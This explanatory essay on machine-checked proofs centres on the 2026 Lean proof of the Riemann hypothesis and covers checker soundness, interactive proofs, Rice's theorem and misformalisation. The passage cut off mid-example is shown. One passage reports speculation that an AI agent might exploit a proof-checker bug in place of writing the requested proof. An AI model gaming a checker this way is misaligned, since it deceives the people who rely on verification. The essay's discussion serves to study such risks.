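# What a trusted checker can certify about something nobody fully understands

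## What it means for a machine to check something

In formal verification, a computer program checks a claim step by step against fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians apply it to proofs, and engineers apply it to software, chips and, lately, the output of AI systems. For most of its history, people read and accepted a proof first, and years later a team might translate it into a form that a computer could check. In 2026, people began to accept some important results whose proofs only a machine had checked from start to finish.

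The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. It is the claim that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lies on a single line in the complex plane, apart from a family of "trivial" zeros. Thousands of published results assume it (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He posted it without a paper, as a four-page note and an archive of code in Lean, a programming language for writing machine-checkable proofs. Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Nobody had read it through, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics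 (quoted in Mint 2026).

One day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They had run programs on it, but they had not worked through the argument in a day either.

### The four criteria and the tools behind them

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to do by hand, so people use proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which are software for writing proofs and checking them by machine.

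The communities' joint statement rests on four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the proof appeared. Buzzard was responding to the AI company OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers at once in October. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, and readers disagreed about what the code was worth. He argued that Lean code carries an important signal, but that extracting it from AI-written code requires running some tests first, and that nobody had yet run them systematically for many of the OpenAI papers.

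His first criterion concerns the formal statement, the exact sentence in a formal language that an accepted proof establishes. Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, rather than writing his own. That definition excludes the trivial zeros and the function's one pole, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. The statement was therefore public before anyone tried to prove it, which helps because a prover who writes both the statement and the proof can, by accident or on purpose, write an easier statement.

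The second criterion is that the code compiles. Lean reads each source file, expands the shorthand in which people and AI systems write proofs, and produces a fully explicit version. Dozens of people compiled the code and all got the same output file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also reports, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This rules out tampering with a definition deep in the library, which would alter every theorem that uses it.

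The code could still prove something other than that statement, because a file somewhere in its 17 million lines could redefine a symbol and give a theorem with the right name the wrong content. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states Alpöge's five main theorems with the proofs left blank. (The other four theorems cover the analogous hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in arithmetic progressions.) Two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche's compare mode, checked the challenge against what Alpöge's code proves, and both found the same statements.

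The last criterion is that the proof is valid. The volunteers worked mostly on an export, a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes that contains every step and cannot run any code. A Lean source file, by contrast, can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious one could in principle tamper with the checking. The volunteers fed the export to several checkers written by different programmers in different languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs of their own correctness. Separately, Lean's own checker went through the compiled files one module at a time and accepted all 175,187 modules.

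Sutherland also had Lean list the axioms, or statements accepted without proof, behind the five theorems. Alpöge wrote in the announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he and Claude had formalised the arguments without assumptions. The list supports his claim, since it contains only Lean's three standard axioms.

No checker had rejected the proof, but some runs were unfinished when the communities made their announcement. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's default checker and a variant named "paranoid" were still working through the full export, and the official Comparator run was still in its final stages. This seems to conflict with the communities' joint statement of the day before, which counts Lean's official checker among the programs that had checked the export. The communities may have meant another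 volunteer's run that ended sooner, or the module-by-module replay.

The complete run succeeded on a rewrite of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted on 25 November. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, after five hours of computing, Comparator in its paranoid mode confirmed that the rewrite establishes the same five statements, and six checkers accepted it. Rubinstein's computing cluster did not allow the tool's usual sandbox, which isolates a run from the rest of the machine, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. Rubinstein had also checked the original by compiling it, listing its axioms, replaying its modules and running one outside checker, and found no errors. He did not run Comparator on the original's 17 million lines, so the six-checker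 verdict he reports applies only to the rewrite. This hardly matters for the truth of the hypothesis, because the two texts end in identical theorems and one valid proof is enough. At the start of December, Root.cz's Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentioned some technical and terminological objections but no documented fundamental error.

### The parts of a check

A proof of three lines has the same parts as one of 17 million. This one establishes that the number 8051 is a product of two smaller numbers:

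```
theorem has_factors :
    ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The first line names the theorem. The second states formally that there exist natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The third is the certificate, the evidence that the prover supplies, which consists of the numbers 83 and 97 and an instruction to settle the rest by calculation. A checker is any procedure that takes an object, usually with a certificate, and accepts or rejects it. This checker substitutes 83 for a and 97 for b, confirms that each is greater than 1, multiplies them and compares the result with 8051. If somebody changes 97 to 98, it rejects the proof.

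Lean also lets an author leave the third line unfinished by typing the word `sorry` where the proof should go, so that they can come back to it later. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, demonstrates this on an even smaller theorem, that 2 equals 2. The goal disappears from the screen as if it had been proved, and `sorry` will do this for any goal, true or false. Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, which is why Sutherland's axiom list was useful. Volunteers also searched Alpöge's code for `sorry` and did not find it.

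In Lean, only the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, decides whether a proof is accepted. The editor, the search procedures and the AI model that writes the code can all be wrong, because the kernel must check whatever they produce. It checks every proof the same way, however the proof was found. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), notes that users who distrust the kernel can export their proofs to checkers written in C++, Rust or Lean, or write their own.

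A checker needs to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a certificate for a false statement. A sound checker may still reject a valid proof, as happened in November. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with a recent release of Lean rejected Alpöge's proof because it uses a kind of definition they did not support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. A refusal like this delays someone by an afternoon, but if a checker accepts a false theorem, mathematicians may build a hundred other theorems on it before anyone notices.

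The trusted base is everything that must be right for an acceptance to establish the claim but that the check itself does not test. For the toy proof, it includes the kernel's code, the compiler that turned it into a running program, the processor, and Lean's definitions of natural numbers and multiplication. It also includes the reader's understanding of the second line. If the author had forgotten to require that a and b exceed 1, the certificate "1 and 8051" would pass, and a certificate of the same form would pass for any prime number. The kernel would have made no mistake, but the formal statement would not mean what people took it to mean. This kind of error is called a misformalisation.

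An author can deliberately enlarge the trusted base by adding axioms. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a further family of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that an independent check confirmed that the code builds and that it relies on exactly three external axioms, all of which Axiom Math had declared. Each axiom stands in for a published theorem that nobody has formalised for this purpose. The result depends on those axioms stating the theorems correctly. Rerunning the checker cannot test this, so someone still has to compare each axiom with its theorem.

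### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone factoring 8051 by trial division tries the primes in order and succeeds at the twenty-third, 83. Someone who already has the factors can confirm them with one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. For a forty-digit number with two twenty-digit prime factors, trial division may have to run through candidates up to about 10^20, while checking the factors by school multiplication takes 400 single-digit products. Much better factoring methods exist, so these figures don't show how hard factoring is in general.

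In proofs the asymmetry has a more general source. A person or program searching for a proof must repeatedly choose which rule or lemma to apply next. If ten moves are available at each of fifty steps, a blind search faces 10^50 sequences, nearly all of them useless. Mathematicians and AI models search far less blindly, but most of their effort still goes into paths that fail. The checker has no choices to make because the certificate lists every step. The kernel only checks that the rules permit each one, so the total work grows with the length of the certificate and whatever calculation the steps require.

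Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. On Sutherland's machines, nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, checked the whole export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 parallel threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The timeline includes a mathematician's working days, so a ratio would mean little, but checking clearly took far less time. How long a check takes does depend a good deal on the program. Lean's own kernels use a single thread and needed many hours on the same file. A short step can also require a long calculation. Five of the 175,187 modules hit the default time limit of another checker, lean4lean, and passed only after Sutherland raised it.

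Checking is easy, but it requires more work from the prover beforehand. The certificate must contain every step, including those any mathematician would accept without checking, which is partly why it fills 62 gigabytes.

### Goodhart's law

A check that works well on ordinary mistakes may work badly on candidates produced to pass it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people or machines optimise for the measure. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it as a means of control. The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." With checkers, the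 optimising takes the form of selection, which means generating, training or choosing candidates according to whether they pass. The key figure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong candidates from a given source that the checker accepts. Even at a rate of one in a million, a search that tries ten million wrong candidates and keeps whatever passes will end up with about ten accepted errors, and a search that learns from its near misses may end up with more. Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had begun to wonder that year whether an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug than to write the proof somebody had asked for. He had not seen an agent try this without instructions to do so.

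### The argument for relying on a check

People who accept the Riemann hypothesis because of November's checks are making an inference that needs five premises, more than the phrase "the computer checked it" suggests.

Premise 1 (meaning): The formal statement expresses what people want to know.

Premise 2 (match): The formal object is the thing they will use.

Premise 3 (soundness): The checker accepts only valid certificates.

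Premise 4 (repeatability): Somebody ran the check as reported, and a doubter can run it again.

Premise 5 (sufficiency): What the check certified is all that the decision needs.

Conclusion: People may rely on the object without understanding it.

To rely on something here means to act as if the claim about it were true, by citing the theorem, running the program or releasing the model. The same five premises apply when the object is a program and the formal statement is a specification of what the program is supposed to do.

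The toy theorem illustrates how each premise can fail while the other four hold. Meaning fails if the author forgets to require that the factors exceed 1. Match fails if the theorem is about 8051 but the number in use is 8053, which is prime. Soundness fails if the kernel multiplies incorrectly, and repeatability fails if the only evidence of the check is a screenshot. The fifth failure is easier to overlook. It occurs if a user needs to know that 8051 has exactly two prime factors, because the theorem doesn't cover whether 83 and 97 are prime, and nobody has checked that they are, although it is true.

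Public discussion of the Riemann proof has concentrated on soundness. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, for instance, says that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This describes Premise 3 fairly but omits the other premises. If Mathlib's definition had contained an error, the hypothesis would still be open even if every checker were flawless. Buzzard's criteria are better in this respect because they begin with the statement, but Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that they also leave the proof unexplained.

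Strengthening one premise does not necessarily strengthen the others. If someone gives each of the five premises an independent 99% chance of holding, the whole argument has about a 95% chance. Checking the proof with five more kernels could make soundness nearly certain, but that would raise the total only to about 96%, because the extra kernels have no bearing on the other four premises. A person with a day to check an AI-written proof will often do better to read the formal statement than to install another checker.

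In pure mathematics, the thing checked almost automatically matches the thing people use, which is the theorem itself. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors, and Maier reports that the combined result passed a full Comparator run. A match is harder to establish when a Lean proof accompanies a written one. According to Torres's summary, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. In such a case, Lean's acceptance supports the theorem but not the text that mathematicians will read. Alpöge published no written proof, so this problem did not arise for him.

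Repeatability mostly answers an objection from Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority, since he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Sutherland's page makes that authority unusually easy to challenge. It provides the export for download, a digital fingerprint of each file and the commands to type. The check needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 of disk space. A doubter who runs it no longer depends on Sutherland's honesty or care, but still depends on the people who wrote the checker and built the processor, so Friedman is right if knowledge requires following the argument. But the conclusion above is about whether to rely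 on the result, and people rely on bridges and medicines with much less access to the evidence.

Unlike the other four, sufficiency cannot be settled by examining the proof, because it depends on who is asking. An author whose paper begins "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" needs only the statement to be true, so 17 million unreadable lines serve as well as an elegant page. A mathematician who hopes to apply the method to another problem needs the ideas behind the proof, which a checker's acceptance does not provide. The theorem may also be narrower than the reader needs. Many reports credited Alpöge with the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", a name number theorists use for several hypotheses of different breadth, but his four additional theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions. An author whose result needs the hypothesis for the zeta functions of arbitrary number fields cannot get it from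 these theorems, however many kernels accept them.

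## What theory says a checker can and cannot certify

The checkers that volunteers ran in November worked through a certificate with every step written out. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a checker needs far less than this if it can ask questions and choose them at random. They have known for longer that no program can answer every question about how other programs behave. Such limits are more famous, but the results about random questioning bear more directly on whether people can rely on something they do not understand.

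### Checking by asking questions

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The renaming is a short certificate, because anyone can apply it and compare the results. What certificate could show that two graphs are *not* isomorphic is much less clear. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but they are not isomorphic because only the hexagon is all in one piece. Larger non-isomorphic graphs can agree on every such feature that anyone thinks to compare. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives the best bound so far on the worst-case time a computer needs to solve the problem, but that bound still grows faster than any polynomial in the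 number of points n.

When Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson wrote *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, nobody knew of a short certificate that covered every non-isomorphic pair of graphs. The paper replaced the certificate with a conversation between a prover, who may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier with an ordinary computer. Both can see the two graphs. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one, renames its points at random and sends the scrambled copy to the prover, who must say which graph it came from.

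If the graphs are not isomorphic, the scrambled copy is isomorphic to only one of them, and a strong enough prover always gives the right answer. If they are isomorphic, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so it doesn't reveal which graph the coin picked. A cheating prover can then only guess, and passes each round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds in a row with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

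This bound holds for every prover, even one who has studied the verifier for years, because study doesn't help predict a fair coin toss. Optimising against the check therefore can't raise the false acceptance rate above the bound, though it might if the checker had a hidden bug. A cheating prover can still make many attempts, but the verifier can compensate by running more rounds. At 40 rounds per claim, someone who tries ten million false claims has about one chance in a hundred thousand of getting any of them accepted.

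The coin is essential because if the prover could predict the verifier's questions, he could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the transcript would be an ordinary certificate. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also explain that some chance of error has to remain, because a version that never accepted a false claim would mean that non-isomorphic graphs have short certificates after all.

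*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses the same game to test AI agents, which play the prover on seven pairs of non-isomorphic graphs. One construction starts from two 16-point graphs. The first has the squares of a 4×4 chessboard as its points, with a line between any two in the same row or column. The second is named after the mathematician S. S. Shrikhande. In both, every point has six lines and any two points have exactly two neighbours in common. They differ because only the first has four points that are all joined to one another, such as the squares of a row.

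### A weak checker and a strong prover

An interactive proof is a conversation of this kind in which the verifier works in polynomial time, accepts true claims with very high probability, and rejects false ones with very high probability whatever the prover does. The class of problems with such proofs is called IP. For a couple of years it was unclear how large IP was, and results from 1987 suggested that conversation might add little to ordinary certificates.

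Interaction adds a great deal to what a checker can verify. Adi Shamir proved in *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990) that IP, the class of problems whose answers can be checked through an interactive proof, is exactly PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Lyuu (2007) describes a typical PSPACE problem as a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. One player tries to make the formula true, the other tries to make it false, and the problem is to decide whether the first player can always win. A written winning strategy has to cover every possible reply, so it soon becomes too long to write down. Shamir's theorem implies that a prover who knows the answer can still convince a checker who has only a laptop.

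A small example illustrates the method behind it. The formula "x or y" is true for three of the four ways to set its variables. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes the polynomial x + y − xy, whose values over the four cases add up to 3. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo the prime 101 and a prover falsely claims that the total is 4.

The verifier asks for the total over y alone, as a function of x. The correct answer is the line x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The cheat needs a line whose values add up to 4, so he sends, say, 2x + 1. The verifier picks a random number for x from 0 to 100. The two lines agree only at 0, so the cheat escapes detection in this round with probability 1/101. If the verifier picks 5, the cheat is committed to the value 11, but the true value is 6. He must now send a line in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so this line is false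 as well. The verifier picks a random y, evaluates the polynomial at that single point, and compares the result with the line's value there. Over both rounds, the cheat escapes detection with probability at most 2/101.

The prover had to turn one false claim into another until he reached one that the verifier could check alone. With 60 variables there are more than 10^18 cases, but the verifier needs only 60 rounds, and using a larger prime makes the chance of error as small as anyone likes. According to the chronology in *Lecture Notes 22*, course notes on complexity theory, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had a result for counting problems like this one on 13 December 1989. Shamir extended the idea to all of PSPACE by 26 December.

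The theorem makes the verifier's job easy but leaves largely open who could do the prover's job. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, no prover powerful enough exists. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that PSPACE includes everything a quantum computer can decide efficiently, so an ordinary computer could in principle check a quantum one by questioning it. The general method may, however, require a prover stronger than the quantum computer. The verifier's weakness is also an assumption, because nobody has proved that finding answers is harder than checking them in the basic case, P versus NP. Fortnow observes that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October bring that question no closer to an answer.

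### Convincing someone who learns nothing else

A verifier in the graph game could learn more than he should by sending a third graph of his own and learning from the reply which of the two it matches. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson give other protocols that prevent this, the simplest of which proves that two graphs *are* isomorphic without revealing the renaming.

In each round, the prover scrambles the labels of one of the two graphs and sends the copy to the verifier. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the original graphs and asks how to relabel it to get the copy. A prover who knows how the two graphs correspond can answer either request. If the graphs don't correspond, the copy matches at most one of them, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time.

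Anyone can forge a record of this conversation without knowing the renaming that matches the two graphs. The forger guesses which graph the verifier will ask about, scrambles that one, and checks the guess against the verifier's actual question. He records the round if he guessed right and otherwise discards it and tries again, which takes two attempts per round on average. Goldreich and colleagues prove that the finished record has exactly the same probability distribution as a genuine one, even if the verifier breaks the rules. The verifier could therefore have produced everything he saw by himself, so the real conversation cannot have helped him find the renaming.

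A proof is "zero-knowledge" if anything the verifier can efficiently compute after the conversation, he could have efficiently computed before it, had someone he trusted told him the claim was true. The order of events convinces him, because the prover had to send the copy before the coin landed.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true and provably reveals nothing else, whereas a patient reader could still extract ideas from Alpöge's 17 million lines, even though they are unreadable in practice. Goldreich and colleagues also show that, if secure encryption exists, every claim with a short certificate has a zero-knowledge proof. "There is a Lean proof of this theorem under a certain length" is such a claim, so a mathematician could in principle convince others that he had proved a theorem without revealing anything about how.

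The verifier still has to know what the claim is and why the coin tosses make cheating unlikely, but he doesn't need to understand the object itself. That limited understanding is often enough, though not for anyone who wants the renaming in order to transfer labels from one network to another.

Repeatability is weakened more, because anyone can forge the record of the conversation, which makes it worthless as evidence to a third person. That person must either hold their own conversation or trust that the verifier tossed the coins fairly. By contrast, anyone can download Sutherland's files and be convinced by them.

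### A guarantee about an idealised hash function

The Fiat–Shamir transform is cryptographers' standard remedy. It replaces the verifier's coin tosses with the output of a hash function, a fixed public function that turns any text into a random-looking string. The prover feeds in the conversation so far and uses the output as the next question. No verifier has to be present, so the result is a single file that anyone can check at any time. The transform requires a protocol in which the verifier's coin tosses are public, as they are in Shamir's protocol.

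The coins are no longer random, since the prover can compute them. To argue that this is harmless, cryptographers prove soundness in the random oracle model, where they treat the hash function as a completely random function that everyone can consult. A real hash function is a short program, so it cannot be completely random. Researchers had long known of protocols that are secure in the model and insecure with any real hash function, but they had designed all of them to fail.

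Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that a standard protocol can fail too. People use this protocol in practice, and it is based on GKR, a well-known method for checking that someone has carried out a long computation correctly. For every choice of hash function, they construct a computation for which a prover can produce an accepted proof of a false result. They can also take any computation and any desired output, and write a version that always gives the same results as the original, together with an accepted proof that this version produced the desired output.

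A false proof can therefore pass for one program and fail for another that behaves identically. Someone relying on a proof about a program has to ask who wrote the program and whether that person knew the hash function, because the attack is strongest when they did. The researchers also give versions of the attack in which the computation does not depend on the hash function, but these need either a very deep computation or further assumptions.

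Commentators disagree about how much this matters. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a post on a cryptography blog, treats it as a warning that idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are insecure in practice. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds it exciting as theory but expects no practical attacks, because the situations are still highly contrived. Schneier may well be right about attacks on existing systems whose programs nobody designed to enable them. But a stranger who supplies both the program and the proof can create such situations deliberately, and people most want a checker when they are dealing with a stranger's program and proof. The original soundness theorem is still correct, but it applies to a checker with an ideal hash function, which nobody runs.

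### Rice's theorem

The older, negative results concern a checker that receives a program with no certificate and must decide whether it behaves well.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, in every case, whether another program will eventually stop. If such a program, D, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, G. G would read a program's text and use D to predict whether that program stops when run on its own text. G would then do the opposite, looping forever if D predicts that the program stops and stopping if D predicts that it loops. When run on its own text, G would do the opposite of what D predicts about G, so D would be wrong in at least one case, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

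In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short form of the argument. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it has the property "never deletes a file".

1. Pick any program M and an input for it. The question is whether M ever stops.
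2. Write a new program that first runs M on that input with no visible effect, and then, if M stops, deletes a file.
3. If M never stops, the new program never deletes anything. If M stops, it does.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether M stops, and Turing proved that no program can always determine this.

The same construction works for any other property. A program that runs forever and does nothing visible either has the property or lacks it. The argument still holds if we replace the file deletion with a program for which the opposite is true.

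Programs that are hard to certify can look ordinary. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test that anyone could practically run. A certificate that it is safe would prove the conjecture.

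Rice's theorem covers only a program's behaviour, not its text, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, so a checker can easily decide whether a program's description is under a certain size. The theorem also applies only to checkers that must return a correct verdict on every program. Lean's kernel doesn't have to do this, because it only checks proofs that somebody has already found.

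### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn the same self-reference into a claim about AI. They prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, under these definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
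- A system is human-level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a task, the system can also solve it with some probability above zero.

The simplest case uses an AI system A that judges whether programs stop and always finishes. Consider a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if A answers "stops", and otherwise stops at once. If A is accurate, it can't answer "stops", because the program would then loop forever. So the program stops, which means "doesn't stop" would also be false, and A can only answer "don't know". But anybody who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that the program stops, even though A can't give that answer.

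The proof is valid. Panigrahy and Sharan also cover randomised systems and extend the result to other properties, such as whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that A always finishes and never enters such a state itself. A version with a time limit applies to finite machines. For any limit T, some program has a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" for that program unless A itself runs for nearly T steps.

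The result depends heavily on its definitions, though. People prove only that the program stops if A is accurate, and an AI system that can write out its reasoning could prove the same conditional about itself. To conclude that the program stops, people assume that A is accurate, and the definition of trust lets them use this assumption as a premise wherever it came from. Panigrahy and Sharan say explicitly that it may rest on a proof, on testing or on both. In ordinary mathematics, assuming Goldbach's conjecture does not give someone a provably correct solution to anything that depends on it, even if the conjecture is true.

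The contest is also uneven because the program does the opposite of what A answers and ignores everyone else. If the program instead consulted a mathematician and did the opposite of what she answered, she could not give the right answer, but any colleague who trusted her could. Similarly, a second AI system that assumes A is accurate can solve A's problem as well as any human. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that each improved system faces a new program built around it. This is true, but it distinguishes each system from everyone else, including other AI systems, rather than machines from people.

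Finally, "human-level" is a very demanding standard. A system fails it by missing a single task for which any human has a provable solution, so no individual mathematician would pass. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result is worst-case and that a system that fails their definition might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

People who trust a checker believe that it is accurate, which the checker itself has not certified. They can sometimes use that belief to settle cases that the checker must leave open. This argument closely follows Gödel's theorem, which puts a similar limit on a formal system's ability to certify itself.

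### Three preprints from 2026

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should obey as one string x. He assumes a sound formal theory whose proofs a program can list, and that a fair share of all strings comply with the policy. He then proves that, for large enough n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies and its complexity exceeds n".

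This is correct, but only because of the second half of the statement. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a formal theory cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every complex instance that complies with a policy, but this does not follow. Suppose the policy is that x must end in 0. Half of all strings comply, including many of arbitrarily high complexity, and a verifier can check any of them by reading the last digit. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each instance, which is sensible, but if his conclusion were true, the theory would have no proof to attach for some instances.

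Pérez-Acle's result concerns a gatekeeper that must decide from the code alone whether a program may run. He assumes that programs have no limit on time or memory, that the rules concern only visible behaviour, and that every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. Under a rule like "never open the safe", every violation can be certified by the number of steps after which the safe opens, but no sound system of certificates covers every program that obeys. For "every request eventually gets an answer", no sound system covers all the programs that obey, and none covers all those that don't.

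A time limit makes all these questions decidable, but a checker that is always right must spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that this obstruction rarely arises by chance, so it is a small worry for ordinary code but a larger one for code whose author might build it in to get past the checker.

Gumbau Mezquita assumes an artificial general intelligence that can run any computation and modify itself without limit. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system that is now safe, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concedes that a verifier can certify one fixed system at one moment. His broader conclusion, that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, depends on what counts as general. A developer could let a system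 change itself only when a checker accepts a proof that the change is safe, but Gumbau Mezquita classes such requirements among the measures that give up generality, speed or exactness.

### What the theorems leave open

All these impossibility results, where they hold, concern one checker that must handle every case. Someone who wants to rely on a particular program needs a certificate only for that program, and many programs have one. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly divides one by the other and keeps the remainder. The remainder is a whole number that gets smaller at every step and can't go below zero, so the method must stop. That argument is a complete certificate, and a proof assistant can check it in an instant, even though no program can decide for all programs whether they stop.

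People can also choose what they build. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that, despite Rice's theorem, people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work. A language can go further and allow only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, so that every program in it stops. Similarly, Lean normally requires a proof that a function that calls itself will eventually stop doing so.

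A gatekeeper that insists on certificates will turn away some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle argues that this is often acceptable, because the gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and it can treat the rest either way. The Goldbach program would not be on such a list as it stands. If its author rewrites it to stop searching at one million, it will check fewer numbers, but anyone can run it to the end in a few seconds and confirm that it never performs the forbidden action.

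## Whether the formal statement says what people meant

A checker cannot test whether the formal statement says what people meant, because it receives only that statement and the proof. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* call this possible mismatch the faithfulness gap, and course notes from MIT (2026) call it "specification risk" and leave it as the human's responsibility. Some of these errors, called misformalisations, are much easier to notice than others.

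### How a statement goes wrong

Sometimes the author leaves out a condition. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ when k is 3 or more. This attempt at it follows one in Xena. Here ∀ means "for all" and the arrow means "implies":

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

In Lean the natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, and anyone who tries to prove it will soon find out why they can't. In a statement that something exists, such as the toy theorem about 8051, a missing condition instead makes the proof easier.

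Other statements have conditions that nothing can satisfy. This example follows one in the notes on auto-formalization:

```
theorem all_odd (p : ℕ) (four : p = 4) (prime : p.Prime) :
    Odd p := by rw [four] at prime; exact absurd prime (by norm_num)
```

No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no numbers. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The same assumptions also imply that p is larger than a million. The contradiction is obvious here, but it is harder to spot among twenty conditions that are each harmless alone. A theorem that assumed the faulty version of Fermat would be vacuous too, and its author might never find out.

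A definition can also mean something the reader does not expect. In the next example, ∃ means "there exists" and ℝ is the real numbers:

```
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

In ordinary mathematics no number has 0 as its reciprocal. In Mathlib 0 is its own reciprocal, because Lean requires a function to return a value for every input of the right type, and Mathlib sets x/0 to 0. Lean users call this a junk value. Another is the logarithm of 0, which is also set to 0. These conventions mislead only readers who don't know about them. They create no contradictions, because "/" stands for a function that differs from ordinary division only when the divisor is 0.

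Finally, the author can replace a hard problem with an easier one. This statement looks like Goldbach's conjecture, which covers every even number above 2:

```
theorem goldbach (N : ℕ) : ∃ n > N, Even n ∧
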